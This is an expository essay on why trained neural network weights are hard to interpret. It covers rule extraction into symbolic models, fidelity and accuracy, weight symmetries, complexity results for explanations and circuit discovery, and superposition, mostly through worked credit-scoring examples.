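# Why neural network weights are hard to understand, and the case for symbolic models in high-stakes decisions

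## What a trained network stores, and what a symbolic version of it looks like

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the program gives good answers on example cases. These networks recognise faces, translate text, score loan applications and run chatbots. Anyone who has the network's file can read every number in it, but even someone who has read them all usually cannot say why the network turned down one applicant and approved another. Such a model is opaque because people cannot follow its workings as reasons, even though they can inspect all of them.

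Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to turn trained networks into readable forms such as lists of rules, decision trees, short formulas or programs. A model written in discrete, named parts is called a symbolic representation, and rule extraction means producing one that imitates a trained network. Other researchers prefer to build the readable model directly, without training a network first. The dispute matters most where a wrong decision can seriously harm someone, as in medicine or lending.

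### Neurons, weights and training

A network consists of simple processing units, the neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, writes the sum for neuron *i* as

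netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + θᵢ

where aⱼ is the *j*th incoming number, wᵢⱼ the weight on it and θᵢ the bias. The sum then goes through an activation function, which turns it into the neuron's output. The simplest one is a threshold: the output is 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. A common smooth version is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1.

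A network's neurons are arranged in layers: an input layer that holds the facts of the case, an output layer that holds the answer, and hidden layers in between. The weights leading into a layer form a table called the weight matrix, with a row for each neuron in that layer and a column for each incoming number. A computer stores each weight as a floating-point number, made of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. For example, it stores 2.1 as +1.05 × 2¹, with the 1.05 rounded to as many binary digits as the format allows.

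Training sets the weights by adjusting them many times to reduce the network's measured error on examples with known answers. At each step, the standard method, backpropagation, works backwards from the output layer to compute whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error. The training procedure then changes all the weights slightly in those directions. Because no person chooses the individual values, there is no designer to ask what a particular weight is for.

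### One neuron, written as numbers and as a rule

Take an invented neuron that screens credit applications. It has three yes/no inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: the applicant has made a late payment, the applicant's debt is above 40% of income, the applicant's credit history is shorter than two years. The weights are 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and the bias is −3.0. The activation function is a threshold, and an output of 1 means "deny". Three yes/no inputs allow only eight kinds of applicant:

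| Facts that hold | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 0 |
| Late payment | −0.9 | 0 |
| High debt | −1.1 | 0 |
| Short history | −1.0 | 0 |
| Late payment, high debt | 1.0 | 1 |
| Late payment, short history | 1.1 | 1 |
| High debt, short history | 0.9 | 1 |
| All three | 3.0 | 1 |

The neuron fires exactly when at least two of the three facts hold, so the rule "Deny if 2 of 3" describes the same function.

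The rule is in one way more informative than the weights. It shows that a late payment and high debt have the same effect on every decision, even though their weights are 2.1 and 1.9. Weights of 2, 2 and 2 with a bias of −3 would give the same decisions, as would 20, 20, 20 and −30, or infinitely many other settings. The exact decimals are a by-product of training. They would matter a little if the lender used a logistic output as a risk score, because late payment plus short history would score 0.75 and high debt plus short history 0.71, a difference the rule leaves out.

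Most neurons can't be described so simply. Craven's example has five yes/no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. Describing it takes three if-then rules, which a reader can still check by hand. The neuron fires if inputs 1, 2 and 3 are true, if 1 and 2 are true and 5 is false, or if 1 and 3 are true and 5 is false. The fourth input doesn't appear in the rules because its weight is zero.

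### From three inputs to billions of weights

Craven and Shavlik point out in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997) that a finite set of if-then rules can exactly describe any network whose inputs are yes/no facts and whose outputs are classes, because there are only finitely many possible inputs. But that set can be very long. Thirty yes/no facts allow more than a billion kinds of applicant. Each fact can appear in a rule as true, appear as false or be left out, so *n* facts allow 3ⁿ possible conditions for a rule, which is 27 for the three credit facts and about 206 trillion for thirty.

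Craven gives several reasons why people cannot simply read the weights instead. A single weight is usually not hard to understand, but a typical network already had hundreds or thousands of them in 1996, and large language models now have billions. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one input can also depend on the values of others. A short credit history might count heavily against a forty-year-old applicant but hardly at all against a twenty-year-old, so it has no single effect. Hidden neurons also often do not stand for anything with a name. A meaningful feature may be spread over many neurons, each of which contributes to many features.

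Weights are even harder to interpret when a network processes images or text, because the individual inputs mean little. A loan officer can discuss a late payment, but not the brightness of the pixel in row 40, column 112. A grey image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 such inputs, and connecting them all to a first hidden layer of 1,000 neurons takes 40 million weights. A language model first converts each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers that it also learned in training. Rules written in terms of these inputs could be exact and still not help anyone understand the network, so a readable version first needs parts with names.

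Numerical parameters are only part of the reason neural networks are hard to understand. Craven mentions Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilities that also have many real-valued parameters. People can often follow them because the points in the diagram usually correspond to known features of the problem, and the links to known dependencies.

### The forms a symbolic version can take

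The credit neuron is small enough to write in all the common symbolic forms. L stands for the late payment, D for high debt and S for the short history.

| Form | The same credit decision |
|---|---|
| If-then rules | If L and D, deny. If L and S, deny. If D and S, deny. Otherwise approve. |
| M-of-N rule | Deny if at least 2 of L, D, S hold. |
| Decision tree | Ask L. If yes, ask D: yes means deny, no means ask S (yes deny, no approve). If L is no, ask D: no means approve, yes means ask S (yes deny, no approve). |
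| Points scorecard | One point each for L, D and S. Deny at 2 points or more. |
| Formula | deny = LD + LS + DS − 2LDS, with each letter 1 or 0 |
| Program | count = L + D + S; if count ≥ 2 then deny, else approve |

The forms are equivalent here, but their sizes grow at different rates. An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold, and it can be much shorter than the equivalent if-then rules. For example, "at least 5 of 10" would take 252 separate if-then rules. A decision tree has to repeat the same test on different branches, so even the small credit tree contains five tests for three facts.

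*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) also lists oblique rules, whose conditions are weighted sums of several inputs, and fuzzy rules, whose conditions are loose terms such as "X is high". Some researchers instead make the network itself closer to a symbolic model. Leandro (2016), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics*, chose a logic with more than two truth values in which a single neuron can define each connective, such as "and" or "or", and restricted training so that the network stayed close to formulas of that logic.

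The scorecard is itself a neuron, with weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5. It is readable because it has few inputs, the inputs have names, and the weights are small whole numbers. A symbolic form makes a readable model possible but doesn't guarantee one, since a program can be as long and baffling as any weight matrix.

### Explaining, converting, or starting with a readable model

One use of a readable model is to explain a network that continues to produce the decisions. The readable model is then a surrogate, which people consult to understand those decisions. Craven's main algorithm, Trepan, can produce such a surrogate by feeding inputs to a trained network and building a decision tree from the outputs.

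A symbolic version can also replace the network. *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction* describes this approach in data mining, where practitioners train an opaque model because it is accurate, convert it into a transparent one, and use the transparent model in place of the network.

A learning program can also build a tree, a rule list or a scorecard directly from the data, without a neural network. If the resulting model is used to make the decisions and is simple enough to read, it is inherently interpretable and needs no surrogate.

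Craven asks why anyone who wants a readable model would train a network first, and answers that networks predict better than symbolic learning programs on some problems. A tree copied from a network may therefore be more accurate than a tree grown directly from the same data. This advantage doesn't hold for every problem, and Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, concludes that one should use another technique where it is more accurate than the network.

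### How to judge a conversion

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same answer as the network it imitates. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gives the correct answer. Zhou writes them side by side, with f_R for the rules, f_N for the network and h for the truth:

fidelity = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x))

accuracy = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ h(x))

Suppose a network is right about 900 of 1,000 past applicants, and a set of rules gives the same answer as the network on 950. The rules' fidelity is 95%, but their accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the 50 disagreements are cases the network got right.

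Accuracy and fidelity can therefore conflict. Zhou observes that when the network makes a mistake, the rules must either copy it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network. Zhou recommends judging rules by accuracy alone if they will replace the network, and by fidelity alone if they are meant to explain it. Rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable as explanations because they misdescribe how it works.

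Comprehensibility, or how easily a person can inspect and understand the model, is much harder to measure. Researchers usually count the rules and the conditions in each rule. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) uses average path length, the average number of tests a case goes through in a decision tree. For the credit tree, this is 2.5 if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. These counts measure only size, so a rule that is harder to understand, such as "Deny if 2 of these 3 pixels are dark", would score as well as the credit rule.

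The framework that most later surveys take over comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, who warned that networks might never realise their full potential without some ability to explain themselves. It sorts extraction methods by five criteria, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues set out as follows:

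- Expressive power: the form of the rules, for instance if-then rules or fuzzy rules.
- Translucency: how far the method looks inside the network. A decompositional method writes rules for each hidden and output neuron and then joins them up. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and relates inputs to outputs. An eclectic method mixes the two.
- Portability: whether the method works on any network or needs a special design or special training.
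- Quality of the rules: their accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if extraction after different training sessions yields the same answers on test cases.
- Complexity: how much computation the method needs.

Consistency between training runs is easy to overlook. If two runs on the same loan data lead to rules that classify the same applicants differently, at least some of the rules' content is due to chance in training.

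### Four purposes

The oldest purpose is to acquire knowledge. In the 1970s and 1980s, much of applied artificial intelligence consisted of expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to a case. According to *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, MYCIN used one program to advise doctors on infectious diseases, another to justify its actions, and a third to let experts update its knowledge. Getting the rules from experts could take months of intensive effort, according to Bloomfield's *Capturing expertise by rule induction*. *Learning Linear Causal Models* links the name "knowledge bottleneck" for this problem to Feigenbaum's 1977 work, and adds that many tasks have no human expert to interview.

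Stephen Gallant of Northeastern University proposed filling an expert system's knowledge base by training a network. In *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (1987), he demonstrated this on an imaginary lemonade factory with nine possible diagnoses and eight gauges, each wrong between 5% and 25% of the time. Training took about a minute and produced a matrix of integers. On batches of 1,000 noisy examples, the system scored about 810, against 513 for always giving the most common answer. It would diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, if the other gauges showed the pattern of one. An engineer writing rules by hand would probably have started from the hydrogen gauges and missed such cases.

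Gallant found it amusing that his medical system, published in 1988, justified its conclusions with if-then rules although its knowledge base contained none. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes the routine that produced them. It lists the inputs that favour the conclusion, sorts them by weight, and adds them to the rule one by one until those in the rule outweigh those left out. Gallant codes true as +1 and false as −1, which makes the credit neuron's weights 1.05 for late payment, 0.95 for high debt and 1.0 for short history, with a bias of zero. For an applicant with all three facts against them, the routine adds late payment, then short history, and stops because their total of 2.05 outweighs the remaining 0.95. The resulting rule, "if late payment and short history, deny", is correct, but it omits high debt only because its weight is 0.05 lower than that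 of short history, a difference that affects no decision. Baron reports that doctors judged the medical rules "reasonable", which is weak evidence of their quality. Gallant thought the system could help knowledge engineers but not replace them, since many of its rules were not pertinent. Zhou nevertheless treats this routine as the origin of rule extraction.

Data mining gave the field a second purpose in the 1990s. Data mining aims to provide insight into large collections of data, so a model that predicts well but gives the analyst no insight has failed. Craven and Shavlik argued that networks were rarely used in data mining because their results were unreadable and their training was slow. They replied that extraction could make the results readable, and that a single pass through a large data set often gave a reasonably good solution. Researchers hoped that a network would pick up a regularity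 whose importance nobody had recognised, and that a readable version would show it.

People also want to check a solution before they rely on it. Craven calls this validation and considers it especially important for systems in positions of trust, such as those used in medical diagnosis. A test score measures how often a model was right on cases like those in the test, but reading the model can expose problems that the score doesn't reveal. Anyone reading the credit rule can see that "credit history under two years" will count against most young adults and recent immigrants, however accurate the rule is. In the early 2000s, engineers also began studying rule extraction to help verify networks in safety-critical systems. If the network stays in use, though, checking the extracted rules validates it only to the extent that the rules match its outputs.

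The remaining purpose is to give reasons to a person who is owed them. Craven notes that some fields need only explanations of individual cases, not a full description of the model. By 2018 the law was part of the motive. Bondarenko and Aleksejeva (2018), in *Methodology for Knowledge Extraction from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, include legally regulated areas among those that require an explanation of the model, and give the European Union's data protection law as their example. In the United States, a lender that denies credit must state the principal reasons for the denial. High average agreement with the network is not enough for this purpose. With a surrogate of 95% fidelity, 50 applicants in 1,000 would get an explanation of a decision that the network did not make. The surrogate's answer would match the network's for the other 950, but it may rest on different facts, and the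 fidelity score does not measure that difference.

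## Mathematical results on why weights are hard to read

Explaining how a network itself reaches a decision, rather than how a surrogate does, requires examining its weights. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about why this is difficult. Their results concern what a single weight can mean and how much computation it takes to answer a question about a whole model.

### One function, many weight settings

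A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into 0. With L, D and S again standing for the late payment, high debt and short history, a network with one hidden ReLU neuron can express the "2 of 3" credit rule:

deny if ReLU(L + D + S − 1) − 0.5 > 0

The hidden neuron outputs 1 for an applicant with two of the facts, 2 for one with all three and 0 for everyone else, so the network denies exactly the applicants that the rule denies. Now multiply the inner weights and the inner bias by 3.7, and divide the outer weight, which was 1, by 3.7:

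deny if 0.27027… × ReLU(3.7L + 3.7D + 3.7S − 3.7) − 0.5 > 0

For two facts the hidden neuron now outputs 3.7, and the outer weight brings this back to 1. Every applicant gets the same result as before, and any other positive number would have worked in place of 3.7. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general form as (w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α), where w is a neuron's incoming weights, b is its bias, a is its outgoing weights and α is any positive number.

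The order of the neurons is arbitrary too. A hidden layer of ten neurons can be arranged in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, and the network computes the same function in all of them as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Two such layers allow about 13 trillion arrangements.

Even the sign of a weight can be a matter of chance. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) contains this pair of networks, each with two inputs x and y and three hidden neurons:

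ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

Every incoming weight and every hidden bias has the opposite sign in the second network, yet the outputs agree for all x and y. At x = y = 0 both are −6, and at x = y = 3 both are −2. The outputs agree because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for any z, so when one network is subtracted from the other, the ReLUs drop out and the remaining terms cancel.

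Language models have even more freedom in their weights. Their attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, use two weight matrices called the query and key matrices. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting the key matrix, because only the product of the query and key matrices affects the output. If each matrix has 64 columns, the weights can change in 64 × 64 = 4,096 independent directions without changing the output.

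A weight therefore has no meaning alone. A reader who finds 3.7 in a weight matrix cannot tell how much the corresponding input matters, or whether it raises or lowers the output, without looking at the other weights.

This explains why inspecting individual weights is useless, but not why whole networks are opaque. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU network design with at least two neurons in the input layer and in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings that the network's function determines completely, apart from reordering and rescaling. The number of independent parameters is then the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. For a network with 256 inputs, three hidden layers of 128 neurons and 10 outputs, that makes 66,826 out of 67,210. A convention, such as fixing the scale and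 order of the neurons, could remove this redundancy, but the remaining 66,826 numbers would be no easier to read. Symbolic models are also redundant, since if-then rules can come in any order and the credit rule has at least six equivalent forms.

Grillo and Montúfar also found further redundancy in some networks that have no unnecessary neurons. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), nobody has yet found a general description of all equivalent weight settings for ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer.

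Training data determine the weights much less than the function itself does. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) reports an experiment on a network of the size just described, trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The experiment searched for changes to the weights that keep the outputs on 10,000 of those images the same, or nearly the same. In the second and third hidden layers, such changes within a single layer spanned between 16% and 64% of the layer's dimensions. These directions were computed for a simplified network in which each neuron's response stays fixed at its current slope, but the real network's outputs also stayed nearly the same over long steps. In a smaller example, a typical step could be about 300 times as long as one in an ordinary direction. The images do not determine this part of the weights, although it may affect the answers for other images. Its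 values are an accident of training, so reading them as something the network learned from those images would be a mistake.

### How much computation a question takes

Explaining why a network made a decision about one applicant is harder than running the network to get the decision, because the explanation depends on what the network would do with other applicants. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much computation it takes to answer such "why" questions for different kinds of models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no answer. It calls one kind of model more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question is easier to answer for that kind.

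A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the case that settles the decision whatever the other facts are. Under the credit rule, "late payment and high debt" is a sufficient reason for denying an applicant with all three facts against them, but "late payment" alone is not. Another question is what smallest change would flip the decision. For this applicant, it is removing two of the three facts. A third question is how many possible cases get a certain answer once some facts are known. Of the four kinds of applicant with a late payment, the rule denies three.

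Barceló and colleagues studied these questions for three kinds of model. The linear model is a single neuron with a threshold. The decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches can merge, so the credit tree needs four tests instead of five. The network has at least one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

| Question | Single neuron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | quick | quick | NP-complete |
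| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | quick | quick | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | quick | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many cases with these facts get a yes? | #P-complete | quick | #P-complete |

"Quick" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. coNP is the class for which a "no" comes with such evidence. For example, one applicant who has the stated facts but gets a different decision shows that those facts are not a sufficient reason. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for a computer that could get the answer to any NP problem in one step. #P is the class of counting problems that correspond to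 those in NP.

The original credit neuron has weights 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 and a bias of −3, so an applicant with all three facts has a sum of 3.0 and is denied. The quick way to find the fewest changes that would reverse this decision is to remove the facts in order of weight, largest first. Removing the first lowers the sum to 0.9, which is still a denial, and removing the second lowers it to −1.1, so two changes are needed. The method for finding the smallest sufficient reason is much the same, and closely resembles the routine that Gallant used in the 1980s. For a decision tree, the method works upwards from the leaves, noting at each test the fewest answers that would have to change to reach a different decision from there.

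For multilayer networks, the proof of hardness turns a known hard problem into a network. Suppose a museum wants to watch every corridor with as few guards as possible, placed at the junctions where corridors meet. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. We can build a network with one input per junction (1 if a guard stands there) that outputs 1 only if every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. ReLU neurons can do this, because a neuron with weight −1 and bias 1 computes "not", one with *n* weights of 1 and a bias of −(*n* − 1) computes "and", and together they give "or". With no guards, the output is 0, and the smallest change to the inputs that flips it to 1 is the smallest set of guards. A fast general method for finding this kind of explanation would therefore also solve the vertex cover problem, and with it every other problem in NP.

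Some of these questions are hard for decision trees too. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees but quick for a single neuron. Neither model is more interpretable overall, since counting the inputs that lead to a given decision is quick for the tree and hard for the neuron. For a tree, it is still quick to check a proposed reason, or to find one with no superfluous facts. Only guaranteeing that no shorter reason exists is hard. A lender with a multilayer network has a worse problem, because for some networks there may be no quick way even to check the statement "your late payment and your debt were enough for the denial".

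Strict sufficient reasons can be long, since they must hold for every possible combination of the other facts. Researchers have therefore relaxed the definition, so that a reason only has to settle the decision with, say, 90% probability. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that this makes single decisions harder to explain, and that finding such a reason without superfluous facts is NP-hard even for decision trees. Suppose the credit rule is applied to eight equally common kinds of applicant, and it denies one with a late payment, high debt and a long credit history. If none of the facts are known, the probability of a denial is 1/2. If only the long history is known, it falls to 1/4, even though this applicant was denied. Because adding a true fact can lower the probability of the actual decision, a search that adds or removes one fact at a time can get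 stuck.

The reversals disappear if one averages over all applicants. The average probability of matching the model's decision is 0.5 when one knows none of the three facts, 0.625 with one, 0.75 with two and 1 with all three. Bassan and colleagues proved that this average never falls when a fact is added. A simple search that keeps dropping the least useful fact therefore finds a reason for the model as a whole with no superfluous facts. The search is quick for any model that is quick to run, including neural networks, if the probabilities come from a fixed data set. The resulting list of facts that usually matter is useful to an auditor, but it does not explain why the lender turned down a particular applicant. The strict version for whole models, from *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024), is less informative for an auditor because it consists of every fact that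 ever makes a difference, which for the credit rule means all three.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews results showing that explanations of what would have to change for a different decision are often hard to compute. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, they are hard to approximate. A regulation that required companies to report the smallest change that would alter each decision would demand something that no known method can quickly guarantee for large networks.

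Even simpler questions can be hard to answer. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into pieces, and on each piece its output is a weighted sum. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that with two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to tell whether there is more than one piece, that is, whether the network does anything a single weighted sum could not. Comparing two networks is therefore also hard in general, since one of them might be a single weighted sum. With one hidden layer, checking for more than one piece is quick, but counting the pieces exactly is still hard.

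### Questions about the inside of a network

A researcher may also want to know which neurons produce a decision. A group of neurons that does an identifiable job is called a circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how much computation it takes to answer many questions about circuits in multilayer networks. One question is whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are switched off. This is NP-complete if the circuit only has to match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on all inputs.

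Adolfi and colleagues showed that the search for such a circuit is hard (W[1]-hard, in complexity theory) even when the network has few layers, inputs and outputs and its weights and biases are small. They also showed that the smallest circuit is hard to approximate, and that finding a short sufficient reason for a decision is hard even with a single hidden layer. Depth still makes some difference. Barceló and colleagues proved, under an assumption about certain classes of circuits, that the smallest change that flips a decision is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6.

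Some more modest problems can be solved quickly. One is to find all neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another. Another is to find a circuit that reproduces a decision and contains at least one neuron that it cannot do without. Deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one, produces such a circuit, though it may still contain many useless neurons.

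Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain why automatic methods for finding circuits have a mixed record. A well-known method goes through the components one at a time and removes each one that has little effect on the output. It runs quickly, so it probably cannot solve the hard problem in general, but it is well suited to finding circuits with at least one indispensable neuron. These circuits may look right on the test inputs and fail on others.

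### What the hardness results assume

All these results depend on unproved assumptions. NP-hardness rules out a quick general method only if P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, is different from NP. Nearly all experts believe it is, but nobody has proved it. The W[1]-hardness results depend on another assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1].

In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing yes or no for each of *n* variables so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition lists up to three choices and holds if at least one of them is made. Trying all combinations takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent below some fixed fraction of *n*. Running-time bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer justified, including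 some that Stargalla and colleagues derived for counting a network's pieces. Their NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

The refutation may do little damage. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, note that the new algorithms take 2 to the power of roughly *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*) steps, an exponent that grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. This is compatible with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker conjecture from 1990, and they show that many of the lost bounds follow from it with slightly smaller exponents. Their method would apply to any neural network bound that follows from a suitable reduction from 3-SAT. The refutation also removed one argument for FPT ≠ W[1] but did not disprove that assumption, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) uses the assumption as a new basis for running-time bounds.

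The new algorithms do not yet make real networks any easier to explain. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type offers any advantage on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

A more serious limitation is that the proofs concern the worst case. They show that questions about some networks, such as the one built for the museum, are hard to answer, but questions about a network trained on loan data might be easier. Some of the NP-complete questions can also be translated into satisfiability problems like 3-SAT, which existing programs often handle well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but think the experiments so far suggest that they don't.

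### Are decimal numbers the obstacle?

Since weights are long decimals and rules are made of words, it is tempting to blame the number format. Consider an invented risk score:

score = 0.37 × late payments + 0.021 × debt as a percentage of income − 0.085 × years of credit history

This model is easy to read, and the decimals carry useful information. One late payment counts as much as about 18 percentage points of debt, and a little over four more years of credit history offset it. Rounding the weights to the nearest whole number would turn all three into 0 and make the model worthless.

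If every weight in the first layer of the previous section's image network were rounded to −1, 0 or 1, each of the 1,000 neurons would only add up some pixels and subtract others. The arithmetic would be simple, but the table of 40 million weights would still fill about 8 megabytes, as much as a dozen novels, and the inputs would still be unnamed pixels.

These two examples differ in several ways at once. To separate the effects, one can change one property of a small, readable model at a time:

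| Model | What makes it harder | What a reader can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The three-term score above | Decimal weights | See what each input does and compare them |
| A scorecard of 100,000 named items at one point each | Size | Look up why one applicant got their score, but not survey the whole |
| A score made of three pixels | Inputs without useful names | Check the sum, but not judge whether it makes sense |
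| "Deny if an odd number of these ten facts hold" | Interactions | Understand the rule, but not say which fact caused a denial |

The last model is short and exact, but its decisions are hard to explain. Changing any one fact flips the decision, no nine facts are enough to determine it, and an equivalent decision tree needs 1,024 leaves. Large networks usually have many unnamed parts that interact. Their hidden neurons may also lack clear meanings because of superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons.

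The theorems support the view that decimals are not the main obstacle. The museum network needs only whole numbers, and Adolfi and colleagues found that small weights do not make circuits easy to find. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that checking whether a given rule holds for a network is coNP-complete, both for ReLU networks with fractional weights and for threshold networks whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. For ordinary if-then rules in these threshold networks, the difficulty in Wurm's proof comes from the rule's condition, so the proof reveals little about the network. But a rule such as "one more negative fact never turns a denial into an approval" is also hard to check, and there the difficulty comes from the network itself.

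Counting how many applicants a single neuron would accept is #P-complete if its weights can have many digits, but Barceló and colleagues proved that it is quick if the weights are small whole numbers. With thirty facts worth one point each, there are over a billion kinds of applicant but only 31 possible totals, so it is enough to count how many kinds reach each total. With thirty arbitrary decimals, nearly every combination could have a different total. For multilayer networks, counting remains #P-complete even if the weights are small whole numbers. Researchers have designed some networks with integer weights to be read as logic. These are more readable mainly because their neurons have to match logical connectives.

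### Which kind of opacity the results concern

Philosophers distinguish several meanings of "opaque" as applied to computer systems. Paul Humphreys, in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that matter for understanding it. The process is essentially opaque if someone with that person's abilities could never know them all. Opacity in this sense depends on the observer. For example, a computer can survey all 67,210 parameters of the digit network, but a person cannot.

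The hardness results go further because, if P differs from NP, they apply to computers as well as people. They still do not establish essential opacity, because they describe how the computation needed grows with the size of the model. The credit neuron is small enough that anyone can answer every question about it by going through its eight cases. The weight symmetries mean that a single weight has no separate meaning to discover, so failing to find one is not a limitation of the reader.

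Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), separates three causes of opacity: companies or governments keep a system secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning works with so many dimensions at once that its methods do not match human reasoning. The theorems concern only the third cause. Replacing a network with rules does not solve the problem of secrecy, since even a scorecard with three whole numbers is opaque to an applicant if the bank won't show it.

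Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three things one can know about a system: the algorithm it follows as a whole, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Publishing a network's weights and code helps with the second, but the results on explanations and circuits show that this can still leave readers far from knowing the first.

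Floating-point numbers matter most for the third kind. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If the lender denies everyone with a score above 0.6, one machine can deny an applicant whom another approves with the same weights, because the two machines add in different orders.

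## What researchers find when they take trained networks apart

Proofs about the hardest possible networks don't establish how hard ordinary ones are to understand. To find out, researchers record which inputs make a neuron fire, switch neurons off, and trace the calculations from layer to layer. In this work, called mechanistic interpretability, they hope to recover the algorithm that training produced.

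Early results supported the case for symbolic models, because many neurons responded to things with no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If most neurons were like this, a rule such as "deny if neuron 212 fires" would be no easier to understand than the weights.

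### Three concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. Suppose a network must track three topics, chess, taxes and whales, with only two neurons, whose values can be negative. It can represent chess as (1, 0), taxes as (−0.5, 0.87) and whales as (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs are 120 degrees apart. If a text covers several topics, the neurons hold the sum of those topics' pairs. To read a topic back, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that topic's pair, adds the products, and uses a ReLU to turn a negative result into 0.

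| Topics in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Chess read back | Taxes read back | Whales read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whales | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chess and taxes | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single topic comes through perfectly, two together come through at half strength, and all three together cancel out, so the arrangement is useful only if the topics rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because neuron 1 has the same value for taxes as for whales.

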